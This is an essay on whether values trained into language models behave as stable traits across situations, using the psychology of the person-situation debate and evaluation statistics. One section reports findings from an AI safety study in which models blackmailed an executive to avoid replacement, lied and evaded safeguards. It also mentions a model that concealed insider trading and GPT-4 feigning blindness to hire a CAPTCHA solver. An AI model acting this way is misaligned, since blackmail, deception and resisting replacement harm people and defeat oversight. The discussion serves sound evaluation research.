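# Measuring whether trained values act as stable traits across situations

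## Trained values, traits and the person-situation debate

A trained value is a priority, such as honesty or care for users, that a developer tries to train into a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that gives honest answers in a test may have a general disposition to honesty, or it may be responding to something particular about the test, such as its phrasing, its language or the role that the tester assigned. Psychologists had the same difficulty with people in the 1920s, when they began to compare how one person behaved in many settings. Much of the vocabulary that researchers now apply to models comes from the dispute that followed, known as the person-situation debate.

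### How developers state values and train them in

Developers usually put the intended values in writing. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, both of which describe how a model should behave and weigh competing considerations. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to models, describes two phases of training. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of books, articles and websites, and so picks up the statistical patterns of language and much knowledge about the world. During post-training, the developer adapts this "base model" to follow instructions and fit human values, typically using a smaller set of human-annotated examples or human feedback on the quality of the model's outputs. The written values matter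 mainly in this second phase, when developers can use them to choose examples and judge outputs.

Post-training makes some outputs more probable in the situations its examples cover, but the model may not apply the same priorities in other situations. Tests also cover only a few situations. A developer that finds honest answers in 95 of 100 test conversations still needs to know how the model will behave with users, many of whose conversations will involve languages, tasks and circumstances that no tester tried. The score is useful to the extent that it predicts behavior after release.

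### Values, traits and states

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values is the most widely used in the field, defined values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. By this definition, a concern for security that guides someone at home, at work and in the voting booth is a value, but a wish to lock the door tonight is not. Values compete, and a respondent reveals how it ranks them when it cannot satisfy them all at once. If a model puts honesty first under one phrasing of a question but not under another, the developer may have trained a habit of response rather than a value in Schwartz's sense.

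A trait is a disposition that a respondent shows in many situations. Traits and values overlap but differ, since a person may sincerely rank honesty above everything else and still lie often. Psychological tests also measure states, which Ye and colleagues describe as temporary conditions, in contrast to enduring tendencies such as shyness or determination. In a language model, the closest equivalent to a state comes from the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. An instruction to answer as a ruthless salesman can change the values that a model displays while the instruction remains in the conversation, but it does not change the model's parameters (the numbers that training has set). These terms do not imply that a model feels anything. Ye and colleagues treat a trait in a model as a systematic pattern of responses that a test can measure.

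In everyday moral language, too, people expect a trait to show across a range of situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells the truth to her friends but consistently lies to her parents and teachers. Few people would call her honest, even though her behavior toward each group is predictable.

### The person-situation debate

In 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the first large investigation of whether children are honest in this broad sense. It covered 10,865 children aged 8 to 16, most of them in the fifth to eighth grades, from 23 communities across the United States (Croom, 2014, *Vindicating virtue*). The researchers used 33 behavioral tests of honesty, altruism and self-control across the classroom, the home, play and athletics. In one classroom test, they secretly copied the pupils' answers before letting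 the pupils mark their own papers, so they could detect any changes. They also collected ratings of each child's reputation among classmates and teachers.

Hartshorne and May then calculated the correlation between children's scores on each pair of tests. Correlation coefficients run from −1 to +1, where +1 means that scores on one test perfectly predict scores on the other, and 0 means that they don't help predict them. The average correlation between any two tests was about .20. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Croom quotes, concluded that a person who does not steal may still cheat, and that broad labels such as "honest" and "dishonest" therefore lose their basis.

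A year later Theodore Newcomb reported much the same for extraversion, a trait with no moral content. He studied 51 boys at a summer camp in 21 situations, using daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at table and what percentage of the time he worked or played alone. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts that the average correlation across situations was about .14, that the most common value was zero, and that the result shocked Newcomb enough to turn him toward social psychology. Both studies tested the assumption, which personality researchers had taken almost for granted, that a person who has more of a trait than other people will show more of it than they do in nearly every kind of situation.

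The debate proper began with Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which drew the evidence together. Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of between .20 and .30 that he said persistently appeared when researchers compared almost any personality questionnaire with almost any measure that was not a questionnaire. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, reproduces the passage and adds that Richard Nisbett later raised the supposed ceiling to .40. Textbooks often apply the figure more widely. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter also by Funder, applies it both to correlations between personality and behavior and to correlations between behavior in one situation and behavior in another. These are different quantities, because a model might describe its own honesty accurately and still behave differently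 from one task to the next, or describe itself wrongly while behaving the same way everywhere.

Critics of trait psychology took the low figures to mean that situations govern behavior and that personality tests are close to useless. Trait theorists had several answers. The one that became most widely accepted, according to Mischel, treated variation between situations as measurement error that researchers could remove by averaging over many observations. Another was that some behaviors are more consistent than others, with how loudly people talk and how much they gesture carrying over between settings better than goal-directed conduct such as trying to impress someone.

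Another answer was that the ceiling was real but not low. Suppose 200 people take an honesty questionnaire and 100 of them later return a lost wallet. If the correlation between questionnaire and behavior is .30, then 65 of the 100 people in the upper half of scores return the wallet, and 35 of the 100 in the lower half do. Predictions based on the questionnaire are then right for 130 of the 200 people, or 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin introduced this display in 1982. The share of correct predictions in it is one half plus half the correlation, so a correlation of .40 gives 70%, and Newcomb's .14 gives only 57%.

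The W. W. Norton chapter points out that an employer choosing whom to send on an expensive training course can save money with predictions that are 70% accurate. This accuracy is less useful where a single failure does great harm. The figure also depends on the even split built into the example. If a model deceives its user in one conversation out of a thousand, a tester who always predicts honesty will be right 99.9% of the time but will have learned nothing about when the deception occurs.

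In 1983, for comparison, Funder and his colleague Daniel Ozer converted the results of classic experiments on the power of situations into correlations. In one of these experiments, described by Croom, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped over and groaning. Among the 40 students in the final analysis, 63% of those with time to spare offered some help, against 45% of those whose audience was ready for them and 10% of those who believed they were late. The correlation between hurry and helping was −.39. The other classic effects that Funder and Ozer converted were between .36 and .42 in size, and a later review put the typical situational effect in social psychology experiments at only .21. So the critics had no grounds to say that situations outweigh persons. The seminary figures also show that a correlation below .40 can mean a large difference in practice.

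The trait theorists' last point was that consistency means keeping the same standing relative to other people, even as everyone's behavior changes with the situation. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the W. W. Norton chapter argues that this is no evidence against traits, because the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue as well. This clears up a common misunderstanding, but it does not refute the early studies, because a correlation already ignores any rise or fall that everyone shares. Newcomb's .14 was therefore a low correlation in the boys' standing relative to one another.

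Funder holds that the debate ended as a serious scientific conversation decades ago, with evidence that traits are real and predict important outcomes over a lifetime. Mischel agrees that people differ in stable ways on average. He complains that most personality psychologists misread his book as an attempt to discredit their field, when he was claiming that they had looked for stability in the wrong place. He proposes looking instead at the situation-behavior signature, a person's stable pattern of acting one way in one kind of situation and another way in a different kind. Both men now reject the idea that person and situation compete for a fixed amount of influence. They still disagree about which regularities are worth measuring, a question that anyone who tests a model also has to settle.

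### What "consistent" can mean

The invented figures below give the percentage of honest answers from three models in three situations.

| | Answering a user's question | Selling a product | Summarizing a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Model C | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 80% | 50% | 80% |

Between the first situation and the second, the models show rank-order consistency: they keep the same order, and the correlation is +1. But every model becomes much less honest, and the average falls by 30 percentage points, so they lack mean-level consistency, which requires the average amount of a behavior to stay the same. Between the first situation and the third, the average stays at 80% but the order reverses, giving a correlation of −1. A company choosing among the three models cares about the order, while users of Model A care that it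 answers honestly 90% of the time when they ask a question and 60% of the time when it is selling something.

Profile consistency is the degree to which a single respondent ranks its values in the same order across situations. Suppose Model A must sometimes choose between telling the truth and protecting someone's privacy. It usually favors truth when answering questions and privacy when selling. Its profile has changed, even though it remains the most honest of the three models in both situations. Because Schwartz defines values partly by their relative importance, this change bears directly on whether the model has a stable set of values. A tester can detect it without comparing the model to any other.

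Repeatability is a weaker requirement than any of these. It means only that a respondent gives the same answer when asked the same question again in the same situation. People easily mistake it for consistency across situations. Mischel describes a study at a midwestern American college in which he and Philip Peake repeatedly observed students' conscientiousness in classrooms, dormitories and the library over a semester. The students behaved much the same each time they were in closely similar situations, but quite differently across types of situation. How consistent they believed they were was related to their consistency within similar situations, but not to their consistency across different ones. A tester who asks a model one question a hundred times and keeps getting the same answer could likewise conclude that the model is consistent across situations. A language model's repeatability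 can also depend on its settings. A model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, but a tester can set it to always pick the most probable word, so that identical prompts yield identical text.

### Which population?

Measuring rank-order consistency requires several respondents. Hartshorne and May tested thousands of children, each clearly a separate respondent. A tester with one model has no such group, and a correlation between two situations can't be calculated from a single respondent. The tester must either use averages and profiles instead of rank order or decide what to count as separate respondents.

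The obvious way to test whether trained values act as stable traits is to compare different models, as psychologists compare different people. If the most honest of 50 models in one situation tends to be the most honest in another, then something about the models accounts for part of the difference in their scores. The result depends heavily on which models the tester picks. Scores vary widely in a collection that mixes old, small models with new, large ones, and this tends to produce high correlations between situations. If five models all give honest answers between 97 and 99% of the time, chance alone may change their order from one situation to the next, and the correlation may be near zero even though every model behaves well everywhere. Human testers partly address this problem by comparing each person's score with those of a representative sample, called a norm group. It is hard to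 say what a representative sample of language models would be, since developers release them in families, train them on overlapping text and withdraw them within a few years.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves at successive stages of training, can show whether training has changed a value in all situations or only in some. A tester can also instruct one model to answer as many described characters, or personas, and treat each character as a respondent. If the characters rank in the same order on a value across situations, the model has portrayed them coherently. This is evidence of its skill at role-play, but little evidence of the values it has when nobody assigns it a role.

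Repeated samples from one model under one prompt can be used to estimate the model's average honesty and how much its answers vary, but they can't replace separate respondents when correlating answers across situations. Each sample is drawn independently, so the seventh answer in one situation has no connection to the seventh answer in another. The expected correlation between such pairs is zero, even if the model's average honesty is the same in every situation.

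### Which situations?

In measurement, a situation is everything about the occasion of a response except the respondent. Researchers studying models have varied the story around a dilemma, the wording of a question, the order of its answer options, the language, and the persona the model must adopt. They have presented the same choice during different tasks, called deployment contexts, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. They have also compared the same model's behavior in conversation and as an agent that takes actions through software tools, and compared models' answers about hypothetical actions with their actual behavior.

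Some of these changes should make no difference. For example, a model's view on whether to deceive a customer should not depend on whether "yes" is option A or option B. Other changes alter the right answer. False sentences are lies in a reply to a patient who asks about a diagnosis, but not in a short story for which the user has requested an unreliable narrator. A model that refused to write the story would behave more uniformly without being more honest. Similarly, Mischel argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect a person to behave similarly in two situations unless the situations mean the same thing to that person, and that someone who responds identically to everything adapts badly.

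Many changes fall between the two. A question about good manners or legal duties may have a different correct answer where people speak another language, so translating it is not always an incidental change. A change of task may bring new obligations, as when a model moves from casual conversation to reporting the news. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which changes should not affect the answer. Otherwise, people can interpret the same change in a model's answer as sensitivity to context or as a failure, depending on whether they want to defend the model or criticize it.

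### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, judges a test by its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which results repeat across occasions, contexts and raters. Validity is the degree to which the test measures what its designer meant it to measure, and it takes several forms. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast something outside the test, such as job performance. It has construct validity if its scores behave as the theory of the trait predicts. A test can be highly reliable without being valid. For example, a model that always chooses option A will get the same score every time, but the score will measure only its bias toward option A.

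Low reliability also makes behavior look less consistent than it is. In classical test theory, the observed correlation between two tests equals the correlation between the underlying dispositions multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If honesty in one situation correlates at .60 with honesty in another, and each test has a reliability of .50, the observed correlation will be .60 × √(.50 × .50), which is .30, Mischel's figure. A correlation of .30 between two short tests could therefore reflect either a fairly strong disposition measured badly or a weak one measured well, and researchers need a separate estimate of reliability to tell which.

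Validity is the harder property to establish for models, because most available questionnaires come from research on people. Ye and colleagues describe a basic uncertainty about construct equivalence, or whether a term such as "personality" or "values" means the same thing when applied to a model. The questionnaire items may also have appeared in the model's training data. If so, the model may reproduce an answer from that data, and its score gives little indication of how it will behave with a customer or a patient.

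## The blackmail scenario and what one test can show

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which language models handled email for a fictional company. In its best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive plans to replace it and is having an extramarital affair. It can accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that leading models used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when the scenario combined a conflict of goals with the threat of replacement.

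The study covered 16 models, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's researchers said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, but in the fictional scenarios some also lied, evaded safeguards or tried to steal corporate secrets. Anthropic stressed that it had deliberately limited the models' choices. The rates changed when the researchers altered the model's goal or the threat to it. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. These results all come from mid-2025 models, and their successors may behave differently.

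A model that blackmails the executive in 96% of runs should do so nearly every time in repeats of the same scenario. This repeatability doesn't show whether the model would threaten a colleague in a different dispute or misuse a patient's medical records to keep its job.

Anthropic's researchers took the similar behavior of models from different companies as a sign of a general risk rather than a quirk of one company's approach. That is a reasonable inference about companies, but when nearly every respondent does the same thing in one situation, the situation may explain most of the behavior. For example, nearly all the hurried seminary students failed to help the groaning man, so we can't learn much from that about which of them were kind. The 16 models did blackmail at different rates, so a tester could rank them. To learn whether the ranking reflects a trait, the tester would have to check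 whether it holds in other stories.

### Why more runs of one scenario do not help

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model harms someone when behaving well would cost it its goal. Many scenarios fit that description, and the model will have a different rate of harmful acts in each. The tester may happen to choose scenarios with unusually high or low rates. Chance may also produce unusually many or few harmful acts in the runs of each scenario. If the tester picks scenarios at random and runs each one equally often, the two errors combine like this:

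variance of the estimated mean = (scenario variance ÷ number of scenarios) + (run variance ÷ total number of runs)

The scenario variance measures how far the rates in different scenarios spread around their average. The run variance measures how much the outcome changes between runs of the same scenario. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the tester's estimate and the true average.

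A hypothetical model acts harmfully in half of all runs, with a scenario variance of .09 and a run variance of .16. The scenario variance means that the rate in a given scenario typically lies about 30 percentage points from the average. If the tester runs one scenario 1,000 times, the variance of the estimate is .09 + .16/1,000, or .09016, and the standard error is .30. If the tester instead divides the 1,000 runs equally among 50 scenarios, the variance is .09/50 + .16/1,000, or .00196, and the standard error is .044.

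| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | .300 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | .096 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | .071 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | .044 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | .016 |

With a single scenario, even a million runs would leave the standard error at .30, because the number of runs does not affect the first term. Running fifty scenarios once each gives a far better estimate than running one scenario 1,000 times, and it takes a twentieth of the computation. But good scenarios take people time to write, so testers are tempted to write one and run it repeatedly.

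A tester with only one scenario can't estimate the spread between scenarios, so they will calculate the error from the runs alone. That gives √(.16/1,000), or about .013, and the tester may report the rate as accurate to within 2.5 percentage points. That margin is correct for the one story but far too small for the model's behavior in general. The psychologist Seymour Epstein made the same complaint about experiments on people, arguing that behavior is often so specific to the situation that results from a narrow set of conditions will fail to replicate or generalize, whatever their statistical significance. He made an exception for events that involve people so deeply that the effect outweighs the peculiarities of the situation. The blackmail scenario probably doesn't qualify, despite its high stakes, because the rates changed when the researchers altered its details.

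The formula assumes that the scenarios are separate draws from the situations the tester cares about. Fifty versions of the blackmail story with different names and company logos are closer to one scenario than to fifty. Anthropic also wrote other scenarios, and VentureBeat reported that models leaked defense blueprints in some and, in extreme cases, took actions that could have led to someone's death. But if every scenario leaves the model few acceptable options, the average result may be a poor guide to what the same model does with an ordinary inbox, where it can ask a human for advice or do nothing.

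### Adding up many weak tests

Epstein's remedy, which he set out in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), was aggregation, or averaging many observations so that what is peculiar to each cancels out. He argued that a single item of behavior is too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad disposition. Similarly, an examiner would not judge a pupil's knowledge of arithmetic by one sum. The low correlations that Mischel had collected often compared one act with one other act.

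Charles Spearman and William Brown had independently published the relevant formula in 1910. If single tests correlate with one another at r, then the total score on k such tests has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from adding up k tests, each scaled so that its scores have a variance of 1. If every pair of tests correlates at r, then a share r of each test's variance comes from something all the tests have in common, and the remaining 1 − r is peculiar to that test. A respondent who is high on the common part is high on it in every test, so its contribution to the total is k times as large as in one test, and its variance is k² times as large, or k²r. The peculiar parts are unrelated to one another, so they partly cancel out, and their variances add up to only k(1 − r). The common part's share of the total variance is therefore k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)), which simplifies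 to the formula above.

With ten tests and a correlation of .23 between single tests, the common part has a variance of 100 × .23, or 23, and the peculiar parts have a variance of 10 × .77, or 7.7. The reliability is 23/30.7, or about .75. If the tester gave the same respondents ten more tests of the same kind, the two averages should correlate at about .75, although any two single tests still correlate at only .23. Five tests give a reliability of .60 and thirty give .90, so each added test raises reliability less than the one before.

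The formula shows that total scores in the studies of the 1920s could be reliable even though the correlations between single tests were low. If the average correlation of .20 in Hartshorne and May's data holds for all 33 of their tests, the total score has a reliability of .89. Newcomb's .14 across 21 situations gives .77. Critics of traits could therefore cite the correlations between pairs of tests, while defenders could cite the total score from the same data.

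A developer comparing 40 models could do the same with ten short honesty tests, which may yield a usable ranking even if they agree only weakly. But the formula doesn't show what the tests have in common, which may be a preference for option A rather than honesty. A developer with only one model has no r to put into the formula and has to use the standard error of that model's average instead. Epstein warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and even lower reliability and validity.

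### Occasions and situations

In 1982, Mischel and Peake replied to Epstein that averaging over occasions differs from averaging over situations. Researchers who average over occasions observe a person many times in one situation, such as the classroom, which reduces the effect of a bad night's sleep or a recording error. Those who average over situations combine the classroom, the dormitory and the library into a single score. Mischel and Peake accepted averaging over occasions but objected that averaging over situations hides the inconsistency in dispute.

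An invented example makes their objection clearer. Suppose that, without measurement error, honesty in one task correlates at .25 with honesty in another across a large group of models. Measurement error lowers the observed correlation, and a tester who averages over more runs of each task can raise it toward .25, but no higher. If the tester instead correlates each model's average honesty over ten error-free tasks with its average over ten others, the Spearman-Brown formula gives .77. The models are no more consistent than before, so a user who knows how honest a model is when it answers medical questions still knows little about how honest it will be when it writes a sales pitch.

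Whether .25 or .77 matters more depends on the decision. A company choosing a supplier can rely on the overall average if it will use one model for twenty different tasks, but a hospital that will use the model for a single task should test it on that task.

Researchers can also average over occasions within each kind of situation and then compare the averages, so any inconsistency between situations stays visible. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, did this with 42 students at the University of Illinois. For six weeks, each student wore a watch whose alarm went off at two random moments a day, and reported their feelings and activities each time. Across 3,512 such occasions, the researchers compared work with recreation, company with solitude, and novel situations with typical ones. Single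 responses were seldom highly consistent, but average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations.

This favors the trait theorists on the point that Mischel and Peake had pressed, though mostly for feelings. Diener and Larsen reasoned that outward behavior should be less consistent because it depends more on the rewards and penalties particular to each situation. The same reasoning applies to language models, because developers reward and penalize their outputs in the situations that post-training happens to cover.

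Diener and Larsen also noted that observers' ratings usually look more consistent than measurements of single acts, because a rater averages over many occasions without meaning to. In an earlier study they cite, independent raters of young delinquents agreed moderately across situations about how apathetic the youths were (a correlation of .42) and how angry and defiant they were (.52). A model's reputation among its regular users is also an average of this kind, so it can be accurate and still predict the model's next reply poorly.

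Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, proposed that psychologists describe a person by a whole distribution of behavior instead of a single level. In such research, people may carry a handheld computer for a few weeks and rate their current behavior several times a day, from 1 to 7, on traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Fleeson found that the typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from one another. It varied as much as happiness and distress, which most people think of as passing states. Yet people's averages were very stable, typically correlating at around .9 from one week to another.

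Fleeson concluded that both sides of the debate had been right. Situations and people's reactions to them explain what someone does at a given moment, while traits describe how that person acts over weeks. He added that some people's behavior reliably varies more than others', so variability may itself be a personality characteristic. A tester could likewise report the spread of a model's behavior across scenarios alongside the average.

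The correlation of .9 may reflect stable situations rather than stable traits. For most people, one week is much like the next, and someone who spends every week with the same talkative colleagues may seem stably extraverted for that reason. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, tested this by bringing 97 people into a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions, where the researchers controlled the situations and 183 observers rated the participants' behavior. The features of each person's distribution remained highly consistent, with correlations of about .80, so Fleeson and Law attributed the consistency to the people rather than their surroundings. The observers' ratings also confirmed that most of the variation occurred within each person, so the participants in earlier studies had not merely imagined how much their behavior changed.

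Developers who monitor a released model face the same ambiguity. If 98% of its replies are honest every week, the model may have a stable disposition, or its users may keep asking for the same mixture of recipes, code and homework help. The figure could change sharply once companies start giving the model access to their email. Running a fixed set of deliberately varied scenarios on each new model separates the two explanations, as Fleeson and Law's laboratory did.

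### Anecdotes, existence proofs and worst cases

An accurate average of a model's behavior across situations is of limited use when a single act can cause harm. Much of the dispute over the blackmail study is about what kind of evidence people need to assess such acts.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses the study as part of a wider literature on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. It compares this literature to the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. For example, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers recorded such feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his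 trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. People often retell how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to hire a worker through the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind to get help. They seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, or that the researcher had to browse the web for the model.

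The blackmail study is better evidence than that, since Anthropic ran the scenario repeatedly on many models and counted the results. Summerfield and colleagues object mainly to its design. They note that Anthropic's supplementary materials describe a story that ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The results therefore show that models can produce harmful behavior but, in their view, reveal relatively little about propensity, a model's tendency to choose an act without instruction, or about how common such acts would be in real use. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he treats his friends at home.

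They also suggest a control for scheming experiments, many of which give a model two conflicting goals and find that it wavers between them. A tester could instruct a model to recommend one dessert, tell it that another is better, and see whether it wavers just as much. If it does, the alarming result may be an ordinary response to contradictory instructions. That would help explain the behavior but hardly excuse it. A developer that trains a model to care about people wants that concern to decide the choice when one option is to hurt someone. If the model chooses blackmail as readily as it chooses the wrong dessert, the training has failed to do this.

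Defenders of such tests can reply that the tests were never meant to measure how common the behavior is. Summerfield and colleagues quote the researchers who ran an earlier experiment, in which a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then deceived its manager. Those researchers declined to draw conclusions about likelihood and called their result an "existence proof". One scenario is enough for an existence proof. If a company claims that its model would never blackmail anyone, a single run in which the model does so refutes the claim, however strange the scenario.

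Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare behavior. Suppose a model commits some grave act in only one scenario in 1,000. A tester who draws 50 scenarios at random has a 95% chance of missing the act, and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers it. Testers can search for the worst case far more quickly by deliberately building a scenario that makes harm likely, although that contrivance also makes the scenario a poor measure of average behavior.

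Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this argument. They respond that a single observation may be an accident, as when a tennis player calls an opponent's serve out by mistake, and that only repetition can distinguish a mistake from cheating. This is a reasonable objection to the TaskRabbit story but a weak one to a blackmail rate of 65% or more. They also warn that researchers who accept weaker evidence because the stakes are high invite groupthink and confirmation bias. They are right that the severity of an outcome doesn't make it more probable, but it can justify precautions at a lower probability, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Finally, they argue that a model poses less risk if it can scheme but has no tendency to, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do, though this reassurance depends on those people meaning well.

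An existence proof doesn't show how often the dangerous situation will arise. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model, and one in ten million puts it in a position like the one in Anthropic's story. At a blackmail rate of 96%, the model would blackmail about ten people a day. If no real conversation resembled the story, it would blackmail nobody, but the test result would be the same. Developers can learn how often such situations arise only by studying how people use the model, and that frequency will change as companies give models more access to private messages and more freedom to act on them.

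Reporting only an overall rate can also hide the worst case. Suppose a tester runs two models through 50 scenarios. One acts harmfully in 2% of its runs in every scenario. The other always acts harmfully in one scenario and never in the other 49, so both average 2%. The first model's failures look like accidents, and its developer can do little to predict the next one. If the second model's developer discovers what is special about the scenario where it fails, they can predict its failures and perhaps keep the model out of that situation.

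## The summer camp study and stable patterns of variation

A model that acts harmfully every time in one scenario and never in 49 others varies a lot between situations, but in a regular way. In a 1994 study, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright looked for this kind of regularity in children at Wediko, a residential summer camp and treatment program for children with behavior problems, particularly aggression. They tested whether a child's differences in behavior between situations, which are lost when the behavior is averaged, were a lasting characteristic of that child.

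### What the observers recorded

Observers watched the children, aged 7 to 13, closely but unobtrusively over a six-week summer, for an average of 167 hours each. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, explain that the researchers first had to decide what counted as a situation. Hartshorne and May had defined situations by place and activity, such as an arithmetic test, and so had Newcomb at his own summer camp. But knowing how a boy behaves at woodwork does little to predict how he behaves elsewhere. Other children may tease him at woodwork, at lunch or on the playground, and if teasing provokes him, a record of his reactions to it can predict his behavior in all three places.

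To learn which features of situations mattered at the camp, the researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children as fully as they could. They then collected the conditions that speakers attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The most prominent features were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers chose five situations that combined these features. Three were unpleasant: a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child; an adult warned the child; or an adult excluded the child from the group's activity for a time. Two were pleasant: a peer approached the child in a friendly way, or an adult praised the child. Observers recorded how often each child responded with verbal aggression, compliance, whining and other behaviors.

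The children's rank order changed from one situation to another, as it had in the 1920s. Mischel recounts that a child's aggression toward teasing peers did not strongly predict their aggression toward adults who gave warnings.

### Computing a signature

The invented figures below show the percentage of encounters in which two children were verbally aggressive. Three situations are enough to show the method.

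| | Peer teases | Adult warns | Peer is friendly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 45% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Ann, first half | 45% | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| Ann, second half | 50% | 35% | 5% | 30% |
| Ben, first half | 45% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Ben, second half | 40% | 25% | 25% | 30% |

The first step is to standardize the scores within each situation by subtracting the average for all children and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how far children typically differ from that average. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 percentage points in every situation. Ann's 40% in response to warnings is 10 points above the average of 30%, so her standardized score is +1. Standardizing removes what the children have in common, such as the fact that nearly all of them are more aggressive toward a peer who teases than toward a friendly one, because we can't learn anything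 about Ann in particular from a pattern they share.

A child's profile is the list of their standardized scores. In the first half of the observations, Ann's profile is 0, +1, −1 and Ben's is 0, −1, +1. Both profiles average zero, so a tester who looked only at the averages would find no difference between the children, even though Ann is aggressive toward adults who warn her and Ben is aggressive toward friendly peers.

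The last step is to correlate each child's profile in the first half with the same child's profile in the second. Ann's second profile is +0.5, +0.5, −1. Because both of her profiles average zero, the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

(0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1)) ÷ √(2 × 1.5) = 1.5 ÷ 1.73 = .87

Ben's correlation is also .87. Correlating Ann's first profile with Ben's second gives −.87. The correlation doesn't depend on each child's overall level, so Ann's result would be the same if she had become 10 points more aggressive in every situation.

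A tester can do the same with a group of models, using the group's average in each situation as the norm. But if every model is somewhat misleading when it is selling something, standardizing removes that shared failing from the scores, and each model's profile can look harmless. The tester should therefore report the raw rates as well.

### How stable the children's patterns were

If the variation had been only error, the correlations between the two halves would have averaged about zero. They averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk, all unlikely to be due to chance. In the three unpleasant situations alone, where the differences are subtler, the averages were .48 for verbal aggression, .45 for compliance and .32 for physical aggression. For whining and prosocial talk they were .08 and .20, too low to rule out chance.

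These are correlations between two halves of the data, so the Spearman-Brown formula can estimate the reliability of a profile that uses the whole summer. Even with 167 hours of observation per child, the estimated reliability of the signatures was moderate for verbal aggression (.64) and poor for prosocial talk (.32).

The results for individual children are even less certain. In Mischel and Shoda's example profiles, Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others toward adults who gave warnings, with a correlation of .89 between the two halves. Child 28 was most aggressive toward peers who made friendly approaches, with a correlation of .49. A profile with only five points can easily reach .49 by chance, and a single child's correlation has to exceed about .88 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The study is good evidence that children in general have signatures, but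 weak evidence about any one child's. A developer usually wants to know about one model, and so needs to test it in many more than five kinds of situation.

Both halves of the data also came from one camp in one summer. A child who reacted badly to warnings may have been reacting to a particular counselor who gave many of them.

Mischel and Shoda found a similar pattern when they reexamined the conscientiousness study of 63 college students. Students who saw themselves as consistent had stable profiles, with an average correlation near .5, while those who saw themselves as inconsistent had profiles with almost no stability. People who call themselves conscientious may be noticing a stable pattern in their behavior, such as reliably handing in essays on time but leaving their rooms in a mess.

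### One structure, many acts

Mischel and Shoda proposed a cognitive-affective personality system to explain how a person's behavior can change so much while the person stays the same. The system contains five types of unit: ways of categorizing people and events, expectations and beliefs, emotions, goals and values, and the skills and plans that people use to act and to control themselves. Features of a situation activate some units, which activate others, and the person acts as a result. People differ in how readily each unit becomes active and in how the units connect. The connections are stable, but each situation activates a different part of the system.

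Suppose Ben has learned that friendly approaches often end in ridicule. When a peer smiles at him, he takes it for a trick, expects humiliation and insults the peer first. A warning from an adult doesn't trigger these thoughts, so he complies. An observer who doesn't know what a smile means to Ben will find his behavior erratic. Mischel and Shoda therefore hold that a situation depends partly on what its features mean to the person, and not only on how an observer describes it.

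In this theory, a value influences an act only if the situation activates it. Someone may care sincerely about honesty and still exaggerate in a sales pitch because it never occurs to them that honesty is at stake. Similarly, a model could fail a test of a value for two reasons. Training may not have given it the value, or it may have the value but nothing in the prompt activates it in some tasks. These failures have different remedies, and a reminder in the prompt might be enough for the second.

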